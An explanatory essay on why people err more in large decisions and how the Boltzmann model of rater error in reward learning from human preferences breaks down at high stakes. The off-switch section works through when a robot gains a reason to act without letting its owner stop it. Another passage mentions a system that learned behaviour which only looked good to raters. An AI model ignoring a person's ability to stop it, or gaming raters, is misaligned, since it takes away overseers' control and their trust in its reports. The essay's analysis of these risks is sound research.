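Thaler's argument about practice gives a reason to expect more mistakes in the largest decisions, even if people take more care over them. He argues that people learn to decide well through practice and feedback. A Wealth of Common Sense, a finance blog, quotes his book *Misbehaving* and reports that he thinks the practice must be frequent and the feedback immediate. A household that buys too much milk finds out within a week, but someone who saves too little for retirement may not find out for forty years.

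Thaler argues that the larger a decision is, the less often people make it. This is generally true in private life, though surgeons and judges make major decisions every week. When a decision is irreversible, people have even less chance to learn, because they can't try again using what they learned the first time.

People therefore have the least practice at their largest decisions. Thaler also points out that some decisions are much harder than others, though economists commonly assume that people are as good at working out how much to save for retirement as at deciding how many eggs to buy.

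To conclude that people make more mistakes in large decisions, he must also assume that extra attention doesn't make up for the lack of practice. This is the weakest step, because people can take months over a large decision and pay for advice. A couple may buy only two homes in their lives, but their solicitor handles several sales a week. Beach and Mitchell's model includes formal methods that rely on outside help, and people should be most willing to pay for them when a mistake would be expensive and permanent.

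Advice helps only people who realise they need it and can tell good advisers from bad ones. An adviser who earns a commission may recommend the wrong product. People still make expensive mistakes with mortgages and health insurance, even though advice on both is easy to find. Some decisions also depend on things an adviser can't know, such as whether a client will enjoy being a parent.

Thaler's argument compares different decisions, so it doesn't contradict the claim that higher stakes reduce mistakes. A shopper might buy the wrong amount of milk 5% of the time, when a mistake costs 50p, and choose the wrong pension 30% of the time, when a mistake costs £10,000. The Boltzmann model fits both error rates only if β per pound is about 70,000 times lower for the pension. But the same shopper might choose the pension more carefully, and make fewer mistakes, if a mistake cost £20,000 instead of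 £10,000.

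## What this means for AI systems that learn from human choices

AI systems that learn what people want from their choices usually assume a single β, but no single β fits both a shopper's choice of milk and her choice of pension. If the assumed β is too high for the largest decisions, the system will treat mistakes in those decisions as strong evidence of what people want.

### From comparisons to a reward function

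A reward function scores what an AI system does, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. Few people could write a scoring rule for a good backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built reward functions from such comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

They worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment, and the rewards in a clip added up to its score. If the two scores are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first clip is

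$$P(\text{prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the contractors' actual answers as likely as possible. If two clips have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that a contractor will prefer the second. If the contractor does prefer it, training moves the scores closer together. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn more of the predicted reward, and contractors compare clips of its new attempts. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

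Since choices alone don't reveal β, setting it to 1 only fixes the units. A gap of 1 is then the difference between two options at which people pick the worse one 27% of the time. The important assumption is that β is the same for small gaps and large ones.

Christiano and colleagues only partly accepted that assumption. They allowed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, because they thought the chance of a rater's error "doesn't decay to 0" however large the difference. This allowance reduces the effect of a careless click on training. Suppose the scores differ by 10 and a contractor picks the worse clip. Under the plain formula, the probability of that answer is about 1 in 22,000, so training pulls the two scores together with almost full force. With the 10% allowance, the probability is 5%, and the pull is about 1,200 times weaker.

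Allowing for random answers has not become standard. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the Boltzmann model as the most widely used, and the usual training formula in their survey does not allow for such answers. AI companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so some may allow for them.

Ordinary ratings can't easily show which version is right. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project on training language models in which raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If two raters have the same values and make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means each picks the better answer about 84% of the time, so β multiplied by the gap is about 1.7. At that value, the 10% allowance changes the predicted accuracy by only about three percentage points.

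### How much one choice can prove

The two versions differ far more when the gap is large. If β times the gap is 10, one choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000 under the plain Boltzmann model but only 19 with the allowance, as in the earlier comparison with a constant error rate.

This matters most when a choice conflicts with other evidence. Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's savings, and she taps "sell everything". Judging by her past messages, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that she would be better off, by her own standards, keeping her investments. Under the plain Boltzmann model, the tap shifts the odds to 22 to 1 in favour of selling. With the 10% allowance, they are still 53 to 1 against. An assistant using the plain model would sell at once, while one using the allowance would have good reason to check with her.

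The overconfidence grows with the stakes. If β times the gap is 2, the tap shifts the odds by 7.4 to 1 under the plain model and 5.4 to 1 with the allowance, so the two assistants would behave similarly. A developer who tested the plain-model assistant on small purchases might therefore find nothing wrong with it, because the problem would appear only when someone made a slip over a large sum.

Asking again can help. If each of her taps has an independent 10% chance of being random, two taps multiply the odds by 361 and three by nearly 7,000, enough to overcome the earlier evidence. But if a fraudster has convinced her that the market is about to collapse, she will confirm the sale every time. If the second assistant counted those confirmations as independent evidence, it would become overconfident too.

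### Raters don't bear the stakes

The woman in this example would lose her own money, and people in the experiments with large prizes also stood to gain or lose by their own choices. A paid rater usually doesn't. A rater might compare two answers to a parent's question about medicine, one of which recommends a dangerous dose. A wrong choice could eventually harm a child, but the rater earns the same few pence either way and will probably never hear about it. The rater has no more reason to be careful than when comparing two poems. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on the average comparison.

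A wide gap between two answers may still make raters more accurate if it makes the better one easier to see. A backflip that ends in a fall is obviously worse than one that doesn't, but a dangerous dose may differ from a safe one by a single digit in a fluent paragraph. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which people preferred assertive answers to factual ones, because facts are hard to check without help. They also describe a system that learned behaviour that looked good only from the camera angle the raters saw. For paid raters, the Boltzmann model is in effect a claim about how visible a difference is, and even a very harmful difference can be hard to see.

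An employer can instead pay raters for correct answers, by mixing in comparisons whose answers it already knows. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, analyse tasks where people earn a fixed amount for identifying the better option, however much better it is. They compare how confident people are, how randomly they choose and how much they can expect to gain. In ordinary choices, knowing how two situations rank on any two of these measures doesn't tell us how they rank on the third. When people are paid only for being correct, average confidence and expected earnings coincide, assuming that people judge their own chances correctly. How randomly they choose can still be a misleading measure of difficulty.

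For example, suppose that the first of two answers is better half the time. Raters A and B both pick the first answer 90% of the time when it is better. When it is worse, A still picks it 80% of the time and B 60%. Overall, B is right 65% of the time and A 55%. But A looks more consistent, because when the second answer is better, A's choices are split 80–20 and B's 60–40. An employer who took consistency as a sign of a high β would trust A more than B.

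Paying raters for correct answers also takes no account of how much each mistake matters. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs and make five mistakes. In 90 of the pairs, the difference is worth £1 to the eventual user, and in the other 10 it is worth £1,000. If one rater's mistakes are all on the £1 pairs and the other's are all on the £1,000 pairs, the first costs users £5 and the second £5,000, but both earn the same, so neither has a reason to spend less time on trivial pairs and more on important ones. The employer could pay more for important pairs if it knew which they were, but the Nairobi experiment found that people who work longer for a bigger bonus don't always become more accurate.

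### When the model of the person is wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so developers need to know how much damage an imperfect one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming and one reassuring result about this.

A model can be almost exactly right about a person's behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. Suppose people who hate speed are oddly prone to driving at exactly 61.37 miles per hour. They still rarely do it, so a model that leaves out this quirk is nearly perfect across all speeds. But if a system using that model sees a driver choose 61.37, and nothing else, it will conclude that she likes to drive fairly fast, when her choice is actually evidence that she hates speed. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can exist for any set of observations, provided actions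 vary continuously. They think this is unlikely to happen in practice, since the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the system observes.

The reassuring result rules out such quirks. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's true reward function and $\hat\theta$ the system's estimate of them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model of it. If a better model halves $D$, the ceiling on the expected squared error also halves. The constant $c$ comes from a condition on both the person and the model. As θ changes, the logarithm of the chance of each choice must curve downwards by at least a certain amount, which $c$ measures.

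Large stakes weaken this reassurance. In a choice between two options where β is 1 and θ is the gap between them, $c$ can be no more than 0.000045 if the gap can reach 10. The factor $2/c$ is then at least 44,000, which makes the ceiling too high to be useful. The condition fails altogether for people with a constant error rate. As an option gets worse, their chance of choosing it levels off at, say, 5%, so the logarithm of that chance flattens out instead of curving downwards.

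Hong and colleagues found more encouraging results. They simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance, and also had 10 real people try to land a simulated spacecraft. The real players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the person improved, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theoretical study that also found the Boltzmann model fairly robust to a range of wrong assumptions about people, while a model in which people always choose the best option is robust to none.

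*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes. But suppose they choose between two options and pick the one worth 2 less. Under the true reward function, that choice has a 12% chance if the system assumes a β of 1, but a 0.005% chance if it assumes a β of 5. With a β of 5, the system will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who are unsure of β to guess low.

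They also tried measuring β by asking people to pursue a goal that the system already knew. In simulations, this helped with short-sighted people but not with people who were too optimistic about their chances. They then tested seven real people in a simple navigation game with slippery controls. Demonstrating a route was difficult, and the system learned more from these demonstrations when it used a measured β instead of assuming β was 1. Comparing two routes was easy, and people made few mistakes, so the measured β made little difference.

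A β measured on small decisions can still be far too high for large ones. Suppose a system measures a β of 1 per pound when the gap is £1. If sensitivity falls as quickly as it did in McKelvey and colleagues' matching-pennies games, the right β for a gap of £10 is about 0.19. A system that kept using 1 would overestimate β about fivefold, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

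Systematic errors cause worse problems. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and had a system infer their goals as if they followed the Boltzmann model. The system's inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. The system infers that the small reward is worth almost as much to them as the large one.

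Chan and colleagues also found that mistakes can be informative. The choices of someone who never errs show which option they prefer but not how strongly. If someone follows the Boltzmann model and errs 27% of the time in one choice and 12% in another, a system can infer that the gap in value between the options is twice as wide in the second choice. This works only if errors become rarer as the gap widens, at the rate the system assumes. If the person errs 5% of the time whatever the gap, a system that uses the Boltzmann formula will infer the same strength of preference between two sandwiches as between two houses.

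### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

A system's model of human error also affects whether it has reason to let people stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors analysed this in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. If the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot has less reason to wait when the person errs more often.

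Suppose a household robot is 90% sure that a pile of papers is rubbish. Throwing the papers out is worth £10 to the owner if the robot is right and costs her £10 if it is wrong, so acting at once is worth £8 on average. Waiting for her answer is worth £9 on average if she never makes a mistake, £8.50 if she answers wrongly 5% of the time, and £7.50 if she does so 15% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should wait only if the owner's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

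Multiplying every sum by a thousand doesn't change the rule, so the stakes matter only through their effect on the owner's error rate. In the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, that rate falls towards zero as the stakes rise, so even a robot that is 99.9% sure has reason to wait when enough money is involved. If the owner errs 5% of the time whatever the stakes, a robot that is 96% sure has no reason to wait, however large the possible loss. If pressure makes her err more often, the robot has less reason to wait as the stakes rise.

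So an assumption that makes a system overconfident about people's wishes also makes it more willing to defer to them. Replacing it with a more realistic model of error would make the assistant that manages savings safer, but could give the household robot a reason to ignore its owner. The robot's 96% may be too high, since it depends on what the robot has inferred from earlier choices. A developer who wants people to be able to stop a machine therefore shouldn't let their ability to do so depend on the machine's estimates of whether it or the person is more likely to be wrong.

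Giving people a personal stake might reduce their errors. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this with online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half the predictions were wrong. Some workers expected a fixed payment, while others could lose part of a bonus for each mistake, either 80 cents out of $2 or 10 cents out of $1.

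Workers who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to accept correct advice when 80 cents was at stake than when their pay was fixed. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with pay for performance, about the same as guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers highlighted the words behind each prediction, and the advantage of higher stakes was no longer significant. Workers who stood to lose 10 cents were significantly worse at resisting bad advice than those on fixed pay.

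These results are weak evidence that higher stakes help people supervise AI systems. The title of Haduong and Smith's paper says that pressure improves decisions made with AI advice, but the workers' final answers were hardly more accurate. The workers had little skill at spotting fake reviews, and the most they could lose was $2. The researchers also rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, so the results largely exclude the careless clicks that an error allowance is meant to handle.

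### Comparing the repairs

Developers could replace the fixed β with several other assumptions. For each one, the table shows how much a single choice should shift the odds, starting from a choice that people following the Boltzmann model would get wrong 27% of the time.

| Assumed errors | Original payoffs | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model, fixed β | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | over 10⁴³ to 1 |
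| Fixed β, 10% of answers random | 2.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| β falls as payoffs rise (exponent 0.7) | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
| Falling β, 10% of answers random | 2.4 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Only payoff ratios matter | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

*How far one observed choice shifts the odds towards the chosen option.*

Adding a constant error rate is the easiest fix, since it changes one line of the training formula. It limits how much any single answer can distort what the system learns. But the 10% rate was an assumption, and the limit depends heavily on the rate chosen. One choice can shift the odds by up to 99 to 1 if 2% of answers are random, but by at most 9 to 1 if 20% are. Developers can estimate the rate by including comparisons with an obvious answer. However, this measures only careless mistakes, and raters will make more mistakes on hard comparisons.

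Another fix is to let β vary between comparisons. Researchers have proposed basing it on the rater's expertise, or on signs of difficulty such as how long the rater takes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a version in which a language model estimates how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a known bias. The higher that estimate, the closer β is to zero and the less the comparison counts.

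In the main test of this method, three-quarters of the training labels favoured a biased answer over the correct one. After training with a varying β, a language model gave the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 42% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed β. But the researchers generated these labels themselves instead of collecting them from raters, and they used 20 examples of each bias to correct the judge where its judgements tended to be reversed. The method improved accuracy by at most one percentage point on four kinds of bias that the judge could barely recognise, so it depends on a judge that can already recognise the mistake. The judge also doesn't account for the stakes, though a developer could lower β for large gaps in the same way.

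Making errors depend on payoff ratios would match how people judged modest sums in Khaw and colleagues' experiment. None of the alternatives that Kaufmann and colleagues describe does this, and it would be hard to do when learning from comparisons. Ratios need a natural zero, such as having no money, but comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, though their ratios differ. Dividing the gap by the range of rewards avoids this problem but creates another, because the range equals the gap when a rater compares just two answers. A developer would need a wider range, such as the usual spread in quality among answers to similar questions.

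All these repairs assume that people choose the better option at least half the time. In Nairobi, most answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test were wrong when the bonus was $1.30. If most raters prefer a tempting wrong answer, collecting more ratings will increase the system's confidence in that answer. The system then needs a model of the raters' particular bias. Chan and colleagues found that such a model needn't be exact. In many of their simulations, a system given the type of a person's bias, but not its strength, did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors.

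Some errors are habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by the same slow route four days running. If the system knows that she wants the fastest route, the Boltzmann model still predicts that she will switch to it on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a separate error. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole ways of behaving instead of single actions, so their model predicts that someone who has made a mistake once is likely to repeat it. In a cooking game where the system knew the players' goal, their model predicted people's moves far better than the usual Boltzmann model. If the system had to infer the goal, four days on the slow route might mean that the walker has a habit or that she likes the view.

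People may also still be learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone whose average loss per decision shrinks towards zero with practice. A system can do nearly as well as this person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But the paper proves that no method can reliably work out how much better that choice is than the alternatives. If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the system can estimate the gaps from how often they choose each option. Both results need a long run of similar decisions, which rare choices such as buying a home don't provide.
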